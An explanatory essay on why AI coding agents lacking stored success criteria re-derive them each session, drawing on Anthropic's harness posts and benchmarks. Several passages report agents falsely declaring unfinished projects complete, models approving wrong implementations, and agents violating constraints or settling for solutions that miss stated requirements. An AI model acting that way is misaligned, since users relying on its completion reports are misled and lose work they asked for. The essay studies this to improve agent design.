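# Why AI agents without structured external memory redefine success in each session

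## Sessions, memory and the parts of an agent's goal

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. The model takes in text, such as an instruction and the contents of some files, and produces text. When its output contains a request to run a command or open a web page, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Developers now give agents tasks that last hours or days, chiefly in programming. Such a task rarely fits into one session, or unbroken stretch of work, and the model starts each session with only the text that a person or program gives it. If no file or database records what the finished work must do and how much of it is done, the model has to work out both again each session and may reach a different answer.

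It is debatable how much that missing record explains the trouble people have with long-running agents. The debate depends on a few technical terms, some of which engineers use in more than one sense.

### The agent loop and its limit

Anthropic's post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is one example. When the user types a request, the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to run the project's tests. The surrounding software checks that it may run the command and runs it in an isolated environment. It then appends the output, error messages and exit code to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model (Vaughan, 2026, *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*). According to published notes on *Unrolling the Codex Agent Loop*, an article by OpenAI's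 Michael Bolin, this repeats until the model returns a final response, and the system then waits for the user.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the model's prompts, tools and files, and contains any rules about when to stop.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Codex resends the full history every time. OpenAI could store the conversation on its servers, but Vaughan notes that some business customers cannot allow that. Suppose each step adds *k* tokens (words or pieces of words). The *n*th call then carries about *nk* tokens, and *n* calls together process about *kn*²/2. Total processing therefore grows with the square of the number of steps unless the harness reuses earlier computation. Each call also gets longer, up to the limit of the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. According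 to slhck (2026), a programmer's account of working with coding agents, current windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, sometimes more. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per step, 100 steps fill a window of 200,000, and one long log file can take up as much space as many steps.

Even before its context window is full, a model recalls any particular piece of information in it less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Engineers call this "context rot." Anthropic's engineers attribute it partly to the transformer, the architecture behind these models, in which every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairs. They also point to training data, where short sequences are more common than long ones. They describe the decline as gradual, and milder in some models than in others. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026), an MIT post introducing a research system called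 Engram, reports both limits in Engram's predecessor, Glia, an agent that designs computer systems. Glia eventually filled its window and had to stop, and long before that it had begun to lose the reasons for its earlier attempts.

### What a new session receives

A session is one stretch of work that starts with a fresh context window. (The word has a second use. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for running agents, a "session" is the stored log of everything that happened, and the post insists that this log is not the context window.)

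The model begins a session with the harness's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the prompt for this stretch of work, and any files that the harness loads automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically loads a file of project guidance called CLAUDE.md. The agent can also use its tools to open the program's source files, run the program, and read the history of saved changes. Unless something stored the earlier conversation, the agent loses it, along with the alternatives it rejected, the reasons for its choices, and any test results that nobody wrote down. In a new session, the agent can read every line of a half-built program, but the code does not show what the user wanted that is still missing.

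Much of the current vocabulary for this comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published on 26 November 2025. Its central comparison is to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. This describes the loss of the conversation well, but it fits the first session less well, because that session has no predecessor and must set up the project for all the others. Anthropic gave it a different prompt for that reason. flyingpenguin's *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, a hostile commentary, dismissed the whole proposal as a notepad under a grand name. That is a fair description of the technique, but it leaves open which notes a later session needs, which is most of the difficulty.

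When the context window fills up, the harness can keep the session going by compacting the conversation: a model summarizes the text so far, and the summary replaces it. In Claude Code, the summary keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. *Addressable Recall Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar replacement in Codex and calls both methods lossy. Compaction removes details that seem unimportant at the time, and Anthropic's engineers warn that a detail may turn out to be critical only later.

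A context reset, unlike compaction, ends the session. The harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written handover describing the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic compares the two methods in a later post on harnesses for building whole applications. Compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate, which mattered with one model that tended to wrap up early as it neared its context limit. A reset provides the clean slate but adds complexity and delay, and it works only if the handover contains enough information for the next agent to continue.

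The boundary between compaction and a reset is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Anthropic's later post describes compaction as summarising the conversation "in place", while the context-engineering post describes it as opening a new window with the summary inside, which is close to a reset. Either way, the old text leaves the window and the model continues from a model-written summary. A more useful distinction is where the text is stored. A compaction summary sits inside the conversation, so the next compaction will summarise it in turn, whereas a handover file stays the same until somebody edits it, and a later session, a test program or the user can read it.

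### Four things that people call the goal

Suppose the owner of a hair salon types "Build a booking page for my salon" and leaves the agent to work. Her sentence is the request, in her own words. The success criteria, which software teams call the definition of done, are the checkable conditions the page must meet to count as finished. The progress record is a stored account of what the agent has done, tried, decided and left open. The stopping decision is the judgement, by the agent or by something else, that the work is finished. In conversation, people call all four "the goal", but a harness can store any one of them without the others.

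| Stored alone | What the next session finds | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Build a booking page for my salon" | What the page must do, and what already exists |
| Success criteria | Customers see only free times; no two can take the same one; a confirmation e-mail arrives; the page works on a phone | Which conditions the page already meets, and what earlier sessions tried |
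| Progress record | Calendar finished; first e-mail service rejected because it blocked test messages | Whether the page needs anything else |
| Stopping decision | "Status: complete" | What the status rests on |

Someone has to derive the success criteria from the owner's request, which doesn't state them. Two careful readers could disagree about whether customers must be able to cancel or whether the page should take deposits. A short request can leave a lot to derive. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a planning agent turned a one-sentence request for a game-making program into a specification with 16 features. A session that has only the request must derive the criteria again.

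A new session can recover more easily from losing the progress record than from losing the criteria. If it has the four conditions but no record of progress, it can test the page to find out which conditions are met. This takes time, and the session may try the rejected e-mail service again, but it can recover the main facts. If it has the progress record but not the criteria, it can't tell from the record whether the job is finished. A log that lists the calendar, the form and the e-mail as finished would be the same whether those three items were the whole job or half of it.

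Real harnesses keep the parts of an agent's goal separately. When Codex compacts a conversation in the middle of a task, it preserves the user's pending request and replays it into the shortened conversation (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Context Compaction*). Compaction doesn't protect success criteria that the model worked out during the task in the same way, so they survive only if the summary includes them.

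Developers can handle the stopping decision in several ways. In the plain loop, the agent's own reply ends the work, and nothing in the loop compares that reply with any criteria. Some developers use a script that sends the agent back to work each time it tries to finish. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, describes a third arrangement, in which a second model with its own context checks the work against a goal or a scoring guide and returns feedback until the work passes.

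### Kinds of external memory

External memory is information outside the model and its context window that a later session can read. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, developers can keep the agent's notes in files, a database or cloud storage. The memory's usefulness depends little on the storage medium and more on which parts of the goal it holds and how they get back into the context window.

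Chat history is the most familiar kind. It can be complete, as in Anthropic's hosted service, where the harness can fetch any part of the stored log. It can also be selective. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports another user's finding that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations brings back the user's messages but omits the assistant's replies. A new session would therefore include the salon owner's request and any conditions she had typed, but not the assistant's account of what it had built. Willison was relieved by the finding, because he opens a new chat to get rid of a conversation that has gone wrong.

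A searchable store of old text, usually a vector database, goes further back. The database represents passages as lists of numbers and returns those closest in meaning to a query. This works well for a question such as "what did we decide about e-mail?" but poorly for "what is left to do?", because the answer may not be written in any passage, and a similarity search doesn't show whether its results are complete or still true.

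Free notes are files that the agent or the user writes in any form they find useful. When Anthropic had Claude play a Pokémon game, the model kept maps, combat strategies and running tallies, including progress towards a target level, and reread them after each context reset. Those notes held both a criterion and a progress record, though no one had told the model how to organise them. Another agent might have written down only the maps. Notes also have to reach the model. Rajiv (2025), in *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory*, reports new sessions that seemed to start without earlier decisions, and advises checking whether anyone had recorded the decision. Even if it was recorded, Claude Code's loading rules determine when the notes reach the next task. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* describes a design that separates what the system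 stores from what the model sees.

A structured record has fixed fields for goals, status and evidence. Anthropic's version is a feature list. Each entry describes one thing the finished program must do, gives the steps for testing it and records whether it passes. A structured record has a modest advantage over free notes because a person or a program can notice when a field is empty.

A checkpoint saves the state of a running program so that the program can continue after a crash or a long wait. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, distinguishes "checkpointers", which save the state of one thread of work, from "stores", which keep information across threads. IBM Developer recommends checkpointers for recovery and debugging, and stores for preferences, historical data and shared knowledge.

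A program can resume perfectly after a restart and still have no way to tell when it is finished. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers, builds an example agent that manages a project for weeks and survives any number of restarts. Its saved state includes a list of tasks, each with a title, a status ("pending", "in progress", "blocked" or "complete") and optional details such as a due date, but no field for what would make the task complete. If the salon's booking page were one of these tasks and the server restarted overnight, the agent would still have the title and status, but it would have to find the conditions for completion elsewhere or invent them. A checkpoint that saves the entire conversation does better, but it can restore only what the conversation contained. If neither the owner nor the model ever settled whether customers can cancel, the restored program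 won't find the answer there.

### "Domain memory"

Nate B. Jones, who comments on AI in a newsletter and a video channel, popularized the term "domain memory." Personal Learnings' *Nate's Newsletter*, an index of his writing, dates his first essay on it to 7 December 2025, eleven days after Anthropic's post. Jones credits Anthropic with the pattern, and according to the episode description in *AI Agents That Actually Work* (Jones, 2026), the episode explains what the company had revealed. In his video, transcribed in Learning Library's *From Forgetful Agents to Domain Memory*, he distinguishes domain memory from a vector database. He uses the term for a lasting, structured representation of one body of work: its goals and constraints, what passes and fails, what earlier runs tried and reverted, and how to run and test the result. He also suggests applying the idea beyond programming, as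 a register of experiments in research or an incident timeline in operations, but reports no trials of these uses.

Jones says that in every run, an agent will derive its own definition of done if it has no shared feature list, guess at what happened if it has no progress log, and find a different sense of what works if it has no stable tests. He says the main failure in long tasks was never that the model was too dumb. He gives no measurements for these claims.

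Two days after the first essay, Jones narrowed his claim in *Get the Cheat Code on Long-Running AI Agents*. He compared an agent's external records to a library and its working context to a desk. After twenty or thirty minutes, he wrote, an agent with an overloaded context repeats itself and drops constraints it had acknowledged, even if its external records are perfect. He thought this problem was more widespread than poor external records.

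## The argument that missing records change what counts as success

Jones's claim that every run derives its own definition of done rests on an argument that he doesn't spell out. It has four premises:

1. A new session has only its prompt and whatever it can inspect.
2. A short request leaves the success criteria open.
3. Each session therefore infers the criteria from the request and from the work it finds.
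4. Earlier sessions built that work, so what already exists tends to become the standard.

If all four hold, the criteria change between sessions and lean towards "finished". Let *R* be the request, *W*ₖ the workspace (the project's files) when session *k* starts, and *C*ₖ the criteria that session *k* works to. Without a stored list,

*C*ₖ = *f*(*R*, *W*ₖ),

where *f* stands for whatever the model does to turn a request and a half-built project into a set of conditions. With a stored list *C*, every session has *C*ₖ = *C*. The request stays the same throughout the project but the workspace grows, so without the list the criteria can change even though the user has changed nothing. A model can also answer the same input differently on two occasions, so two sessions that start from identical files may still work to different criteria.

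When success criteria change between sessions, they can become harder to meet as well as easier. An agent that finds a salon's half-built booking page might decide that the salon also needs gift vouchers and a loyalty scheme, and if every session added requirements like these, the project would never end. Agents would lean towards calling the project finished only if seeing the existing work led them to lower their standard towards what was already built.

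### An illustration with 200 features

Suppose a user wants 200 features, a realistic number given that Anthropic had an agent list over 200 for a copy of the claude.ai website. An agent starts a new session with 60 of them built and no feature list. It reads the code, runs the program and lists what such a program ought to do. The list has 66 entries: the 60 features it has seen working and six that are obviously missing. The agent builds the six, tests everything and reports that the program is 100% complete, although it has only 66 of the 200 features the user wants, or 33%.

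The session may have tested all 66 features carefully and been wrong only about the total. If the original list had been in a file, the same six features would have moved the count from 60 to 66 out of 200, and 134 entries would still be marked as failing.

Suppose a script keeps starting new sessions, and each one lists a tenth more features than it finds in the program. The program passes 200 features in the thirteenth session, after twelve false reports of completion. The user eventually gets the whole program, so a shrunken list causes most of its harm when somebody believes the report and stops the project.

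### Twenty chances to stop

Suppose a project needs 20 sessions, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly ending it. The probability that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance that the project is wrongly ended. The risk passes one half in the fourteenth session. It accumulates because a single wrong "finished" verdict ends the project, no matter how many earlier sessions correctly judged the work unfinished.

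The chance of a false ending within 20 sessions is much lower if the risk depends mainly on the project rather than the session. Suppose that three in four projects look so plainly unfinished that no session would stop, while the fourth looks complete and gives each session a 20% chance of stopping. The average risk per session is still 5%, but the chance over 20 sessions is now a quarter of 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 25%. If all sessions on a project always reached the same verdict, it would be only 5%. A risk that rises over time makes almost no difference. If it climbs evenly from zero to 10% over the 20 sessions, and the sessions are otherwise independent, the total stays within one percentage point of 64%.

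Let *h*ₖ be the chance that session *k* ends the project, given that the project survived every earlier session. The chance that the project ends within 20 sessions is 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*₂₀). This formula covers all these cases, whether or not the sessions are independent. The mistake is to use the average over all projects for every *h*ₖ. In the mixed example, the projects that survive the first few sessions are mostly the safe ones, so *h*ₖ falls as *k* increases.

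Some evidence suggests that repeated verdicts are correlated. In a spot check reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model graded the same 82 pairs twice and reached the same verdict on 71. Another grading model changed only a few verdicts over five passes through one set of questions, all on borderline cases. If stopping decisions follow the same pattern, false endings will be concentrated in projects that look almost finished.

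Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how small risks accumulate over real programming work. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the files left by the previous request. Hidden tests then check its work, but the agent never sees the results. The failure rate was 3–6% per request and did not fall as the chains went on. At those rates, between 29% and 54% of chains would be free of errors after 20 requests. The actual share ranged from 27.5% to 55.8% across the ten models.

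The failures still clustered. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 16% of the chains and none failed another 16%, although fewer than one chain would be expected in the two groups combined if failures were independent. Multiplying probabilities can therefore give a fair average over many projects but a poor forecast for any one of them. The benchmark also records incorrect work rather than decisions to stop early, because the next request comes regardless. The 5% risk of a false ending therefore remains an assumption.

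### What a new session can still find out

The first premise is nearly true by construction, since the model keeps nothing between calls, but "whatever it can inspect" may include a lot. A compaction summary can repeat the criteria. The version history, with its short message for each saved change, shows what earlier sessions did and in what order. Half-written functions and "to do" comments point to work that somebody meant to finish. A failing test for the salon's confirmation e-mail is a success criterion that the computer can check, even if nobody on the project thinks of it as memory. A fairer formula is therefore *C*ₖ = *f*(*R*, *W*ₖ, *H*ₖ), where *H*ₖ is the records that happen to survive.

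Most of those records describe the past but don't show what is still missing. Tests written in advance are the main exception, and a project has them only if someone worked out the criteria early.

Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark partly tests how well a repository preserves criteria by itself. Each session receives the full specification of its own request, but earlier specifications survive only through the code and its tests. In 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request, and the test usually belonged to the agent's own earlier work. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the current request did not touch. One would expect this if repositories preserve criteria imperfectly, but the researchers had no comparison group that kept the earlier specifications, and an agent can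 also break a feature when it has the specification.

### How much a short request leaves open

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a request leaves something out. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote a complete version of each, plus six versions with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. One complete version asked for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal identified the file but not what to produce. They ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all.

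The researchers judged every run against the complete version. Success fell from 76.5% with full information to 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one. Part of that fall comes from agents that stopped to ask the user a question, because the experiment gave them no answer. If those runs had gone as well as the matching runs with full information, success with a missing goal would have been about 37%. Some of the remaining failures may also have been reasonable readings of a vague request. This supports the premise, since an open request allows several reasonable readings.

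The results for missing constraints are closer to the case of an agent that reports a finished project. When the researchers removed restrictions from the request, such as a ban on opening certain data, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full information. In each of those completed runs, the agent violated a removed restriction.

Some omissions matter more than others. *RealSWE* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on realistic user requests, recommends that users state the desired behaviour when they ask for a bug fix and their motivation when they ask for a new feature, but it does not recommend long, formal descriptions for every job. The paper warns that its findings may not fully apply to the strongest models.

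### Where sessions get their criteria

An agent that lacks a criterion doesn't have to infer it from the workspace. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents' behaviour, distinguishes five responses to missing information: ask and wait, ask while carrying on, proceed with a stated assumption, treat an assumption as established fact, or silently omit the part that depends on the missing information. The argument about missing records applies best when the agent makes an assumption without stating it. If the agent asks, the user supplies the criterion, and if it states its assumption, the user can correct it. Even then, a new session won't have the user's answer unless somebody writes it down.

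Agents seldom ask for clarification, and how often they do depends on the harness as well as the model. In the underspecified versions of Huang and colleagues' tasks, agents did so in 8.5–10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. *SWE-Clar* (2026) requires the agent to ask a simulated client about unclear requirements before building anything. It then scores the software and, separately, the agent's answers to questions about the requirements. Most evaluations score only the work, so they can't show whether an agent misunderstood the criteria or understood them and failed to meet them.

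An agent can reasonably infer criteria from existing code. To remedy incomplete task specifications, *RealSWE* proposes that an agent infer the missing behaviour or motivation from the request and the repository, and add it to the specification before starting work. In a project with many sessions, the problem arises when the agent repeats this inference each time and discards the previous result. If it saved the expanded specification where later sessions would read it, the project would have a stored list of criteria from the first session onwards.

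Results certainly vary when a model repeats the same task. Across Huang and colleagues' underspecified tasks, the model with the highest average success succeeded at least once in three runs in 39.9% of cases, but in all three runs in only 11.0%. The runs may have differed in execution rather than in their idea of the goal, so these figures don't establish how much repeated inferences of the goal would differ. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) offers a more distant comparison. A model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times, each time in a new context window. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.664, where 1 means identical. Answers about which data and sources the paper used were more consistent, at 0.750, while answers to open-ended questions varied more. Asking what a program should contain is more like the open-ended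 questions, whereas asking what it already contains is more like the descriptive ones.

### Whether existing work becomes the standard

No published experiment appears to have had successive sessions on one project list their success criteria and then compared the lists. The claim that existing work becomes the standard is therefore an inference from behaviour. For example, Anthropic observed later sessions that saw progress and declared the job done. A session that had the right criteria but overestimated how many the program met would behave the same way.

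Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, studied a related problem, in which the user reveals the criteria gradually. They turned 20 machine-learning papers into scripts of about 60 coding requests each. Claude Code and Codex had to build each paper's method from requests that revealed it piece by piece. In the control condition, the same agents received the whole paper at the start. A model then scored 371 components of the finished programs from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful to the design). An audit found that 358 of these components were part of the final design and could be recovered from the conversation, so the agents had nearly all the information they needed, though it was often scattered.

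| System | Component score, whole paper at start | Component score, gradual | Reuse of earlier modules, whole paper at start | Reuse of earlier modules, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.031 | 2.718 | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| Codex | 3.245 | 3.242 | 0.289 | 0.148 |

One finding that supports the premise is that the share of the agent's own tests that passed had little correlation with how faithfully the program followed the design. An agent's tests can confirm what it built without checking what the user asked for. If a later session ran those tests and they all passed, it would have evidence that the work was complete, but that evidence would be based on the existing program rather than the user's request.

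The reuse figures are evidence against the premise. Gradual disclosure roughly halved the share of the earlier modules' functions that later code used, on both systems. In one project, a network for modelling large biomolecules, a three-part update rule had been settled in conversation by the fortieth of 97 requests, and the agent built it as a separate module. The final program bypassed that module and dropped one of the three parts. This happened over one long interaction, though, not in sessions that started with no record of the conversation.

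Models also differ in how readily they accept finished work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review implementations from their benchmark, with each wrong version paired with a correct one. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong versions, the leniency expected from the premise. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter and rejected 41–58% of the correct versions. An agent using one of these three might reopen finished features instead of declaring the project complete.

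Agents can correct some errors of judgement by running the program. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents often fail to notice their own mistakes in reasoning, yet recover because feedback from the environment reveals them. A missing feature may produce no such feedback. For example, a booking page that never sends confirmation e-mails can run without an error message unless somebody has written a test for the e-mails.

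Poor work in later sessions doesn't show that the criteria changed, either. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents extended their own programs through a series of checkpoints as the specification evolved. The best agent passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and code structure deteriorated in 77% of the runs. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, a request failed about twice as often in a broken repository as in a clean one. The agents in both studies had a specification for the current step, so the existing code could make a session fail without changing the agent's goal.

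### Whether the claim is true by definition

A user can remove the uncertainty about the criteria by sending a full specification to every session, but that specification is itself external memory. If all external memory counts as structured, the claim is true by definition, because any session without structured memory lacks the criteria and has to infer them.

The claim is more informative if it separates persistence from structure. Persistence means the same text reaches every session, whether or not it has fixed fields. A user who pastes the same two pages of prose into every prompt has persistence without structure. If that works as well as a feature list, the list's format contributes nothing.

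Prose may not be enough. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested whether coding agents could turn written specifications into automatic checks that catch faulty programs and accept correct ones. The four agents did both on only 45–63% of 291 tasks. They missed the fault on 18–35% of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15–27%. Two sessions that read the same prose could therefore apply different tests, so *C*ₖ = *C* is too optimistic for prose. If *S* is the stored text, the session works to *C*ₖ = *g*(*S*), where *g* is the model's interpretation. The criteria stay fixed only to the extent that *S* leaves little to interpret.

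The way a project arrived at its requirements also affects the result. *SpecPath* (2026) gave coding agents the same final requirements either directly or through a history of revisions. Average accuracy barely changed, but of 100 sets of runs that succeeded with the direct version, 35 failed with at least one equivalent history. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of these failures, since one was enough to count. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to store a long conversation and rely on each session to work out which requirements still apply. A short list of current requirements would remove that step, even if it had no other fields.

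An agent can stop applying even a clear requirement during a session. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a failure in which an agent considers a solution that meets a stated requirement, then settles for one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. By the time it decides, the agent's assumptions include its own conclusions as well as the task description. The weaker solution meets the requirement under those assumptions, so the agent is in effect applying a different criterion from the written one, which hasn't changed.

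Systems that store project records improve results, but the trials so far don't isolate the cause. Yan and colleagues built ProjectGuard, which keeps one record of design commitments and another of how the code is organised, and writes a brief from them before each request. It raised Claude Code's component score from 2.718 to 3.000, closing 90% of the gap with the control condition. On Codex, where the gap was tiny, the score rose little, though later code reused more of the earlier modules. ProjectGuard combines persistence, structure, a new brief for every request and occasional restarts, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish which of these are necessary.

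*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested structured records on sets of related bugs that an agent worked through in one continuous run. The share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, which hints that organised records can help even within a single session. However, the system also searched for code that a change might affect and issued reminders, so the improvement may not be due to the records alone. The number of previously passing tests that the agent broke also rose, from 16 to 23.

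In another trial, the agent had to reproduce a paper's data-compression results. The targets were 57.50 and 56.75 bits per value, and the agent reached 56.67 and 56.63. It recorded the mismatch, noted that further calibration might be needed, and stopped.

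## What goes wrong from one session to the next

In November 2025, Anthropic described giving an agent only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic called a frontier coding model, and worked in a loop across many context windows. It did not build a web application fit for real customers, and it failed in two ways.

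The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. It often ran out of context partway through a feature, leaving half-written code and no notes. In the next session, the new agent had to guess what had been done, and it spent substantial time getting the basic application to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries didn't always give the next agent clear instructions.

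The other failure came later, when the application already had some working features. An agent starting a new session would see the progress and declare the job done. It lacked a list of success criteria, which a log of finished features can't replace.

The session boundary only partly explains the trouble with half-built features, because the agent had already taken on too much and the boundary made that mistake more damaging. The effects can also continue after the feature is repaired. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that bugs from one session get worse as later sessions build on them. In the claude.ai project, each session therefore started a chat, sent a message and checked for a reply before adding anything.

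This evidence is a developer's account of its own experiments, written to introduce a remedy (a feature list and a progress file). Anthropic published no rates, so a reader can't tell how many projects the engineers ran, how many ended with a false report of completion, or how much of the application had been built by then. The wording ("tended to" and "would often") suggests that the failure happened in more than one run. In a later post, Anthropic claims that this line of work had shown that harness design has a substantial effect, but judging the size of that effect would require failure rates with and without the harness.

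### Repeated investigation and repeated mistakes

An agent learns more in a session than it writes into the files. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, lists abandoned sub-goals among the things an ordinary agent discards when a task ends. An approach the agent tried and removed may leave no trace in the current files, so the agent may try it again in the next session.

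In *Codified Context* (2026), Vasilopoulos, whose background is in chemistry, describes using Claude Code to write all 108,000 lines of a multiplayer game in 283 sessions over 70 days of part-time work. For the first ten days, the agent's only persistent record was a file of about 100 lines. Many of the later documents were responses to problems. For example, the game had to calculate identical results on every player's computer, and when bugs kept breaking this, Vasilopoulos had to explain the theory to the agent in full again. The agent also kept confusing the game's several coordinate systems. By the end, the project's documents ran to about 26,000 lines, roughly a quarter of the length of the code.

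Those sessions lacked background knowledge of the project, which a person had been supplying from one session to the next. A list of success criteria or a log of finished work may not contain that knowledge. Vasilopoulos's rule of thumb is to write down anything that needs explaining twice.

The game's shop took several rounds of correction. The agent first sent every shop message by a method that doesn't guarantee delivery, so players sometimes kept seeing a shop window that had closed. Guaranteeing delivery for every message fixed that, but it wasted bandwidth on cursor positions, which the game sent 60 times a second. Vasilopoulos worked out by hand which messages needed which method, and the answer was recorded in a 126-line document. The next feature of this kind, a selection dial, used the right methods on the first attempt. Vasilopoulos concludes that the document saved the agent from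 repeating the trial and error. That is plausible, but the agent could also have copied the finished shop code, and nobody built the dial without the document for comparison.

Five attempts failed to fix another bug. After a change to the game's clocks in 12 files, the host's computer and the players' computers began to compute different outcomes for the same fights. The debugging conversation filled the context window five times and produced 84 edits. An agent with a 915-line document on the game's networking then found three faults that the earlier attempts had missed, including a wrong sign in a formula. It also advised using a count of shots fired instead of the time, which fixed the bug. Vasilopoulos credits the knowledge in the document, but had also narrowed the problem down by reading logs before calling on that agent. The paper makes no causal claims about any of its cases, partly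 because the developer was gaining experience throughout.

Repeated investigation costs money even when it reaches the right answer. Vasilopoulos cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which coding agents had a 29% lower median running time and produced 17% less output when a project had an AGENTS.md file of standing instructions. An agent that can read the test command in a file doesn't have to search for it, though the study doesn't establish that this accounts for the difference. *Agent Psychosis*, an essay critical of current practice with coding agents, objects to loops that restart from scratch because each restart gives up the chance to reuse context the system has already processed.

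Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal designed a benchmark that could measure what agents carry forward. Their *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) arranges 273 real programming tasks from eight Python projects into sequences, taking account of date and difficulty. Let *s*ᵢ be the success rate on task *i* when the agent has the experience of the earlier tasks, and *z*ᵢ the success rate on the same task without it. For a sequence of *n* tasks, the benefit of experience, which they call forward transfer, is

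FT = [(*s*₂ − *z*₂) + (*s*₃ − *z*₃) + … + (*s*ₙ − *z*ₙ)] / (*n* − 1).

If the agent carried nothing useful forward, each pair would differ only by chance and FT would be near zero.

In the pilot, Joshi and colleagues ran several models with and without a searchable memory of earlier attempts, but the results were inconclusive. Pass rates were generally below 8.5%, and memory either didn't change them or lowered them slightly. They blame testing software that didn't fit their version of the tasks, and note that the memory probably held mostly failed attempts. They proposed a proper comparison with new testing software but had not yet run it.

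They also found that correct solutions to two different tasks shared, on average, only about 11% of their combined vocabulary of code tokens. An agent that remembered an old solution might therefore have little to copy, even within one project. When the researchers put an unrelated task and its solution before a new task in the prompt, the model's answer changed considerably. They didn't compare this change with the variation between two answers to the same prompt, so some of it may be ordinary randomness.

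### Lost conventions and broken constraints

Code can follow a convention in many places without stating the rule. In Vasilopoulos's game, permanent player data had to go to disk, and temporary data had to stay in memory while a player moved between levels. An agent that stored data in the wrong place could make a temporary bonus permanent or lose a player's gold at the next restart, and the program would still run. A 283-line document explained the rule. It came up in 74 sessions over four weeks, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs in saving. Because the document was in place, this result can't show how often agents would have broken the rule without it.

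Cuadron and Gupta's chains of programming requests don't settle this either, because agents can also break a rule that is in front of them.

*From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Its test set, MemoryCode, has 360 artificial histories of a new employee's conversations with a mentor, each one to 100 sessions long. The mentor mixes simple coding rules, such as starting every function name with "g_", with remarks on other subjects, and sometimes changes the rules later. The model then has to write code, and a program checks whether the code follows the current rules. The one model checked without the rules in its prompt almost never followed them by accident.

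GPT-4o scored about 0.9 out of 1 when its prompt contained nothing but a single rule. Its score was 0.14 lower on histories of fewer than 15 sessions and fell to 0.30 on histories of more than 15. Near 100 sessions, every model tested scored around 0.1.

The models had the entire history in the prompt, so these scores don't show forgetting between sessions. The longest history, at 63,000 tokens, fitted in every model's context window. When the researchers gave a model called Command R+ only the rules and their updates, without the rest of the conversation, it did almost as badly. A search system that picked out relevant passages didn't help either. Scores fell as a rule went through more changes, which suggests that the models struggled to work out which version was current. In one example, the mentor changed the required ending for variable names from "_n" to "_z", and GPT-4o went on using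 "_n".

The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. But as with the revision histories in *SpecPath*, a complete record can mislead an agent because it also includes the old rule.

Models also break rules within a single session. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026), a user set out detailed rules and the model repeated them back point by point. In the next round, it added a forbidden language label, reproduced lines of code the user had told it to omit, and skipped the explanation required before any code. A broken rule is therefore evidence of missing memory only if the rule was absent from the model's context. Checking this requires the exact text the model received, which a user looking at the finished program doesn't have.

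### Conflicting plans and reversed decisions

Some projects have too many records. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, spent months trying to make coding agents plan in Markdown, a plain-text format, before he built an issue tracker for them called Beads. According to AI-written notes on the same web page as his *Introducing Beads* (Yegge, 2025), his previous project had 605 obsolete plans and collapsed in its fifth week because of them and an unsuitable software architecture.

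In *Beads for Blobfish* (2025), Yegge describes running more than 50 agent sessions a day. Each lasted five to ten minutes because he found that agents became slow, expensive and less capable after using 10–15% of the context window. Before a session ended, the agent wrote down what it knew, usually in a new file. He thinks this works under light use, but once a program had grown beyond 10,000 to 20,000 lines, these plans went out of date and contradicted one another.

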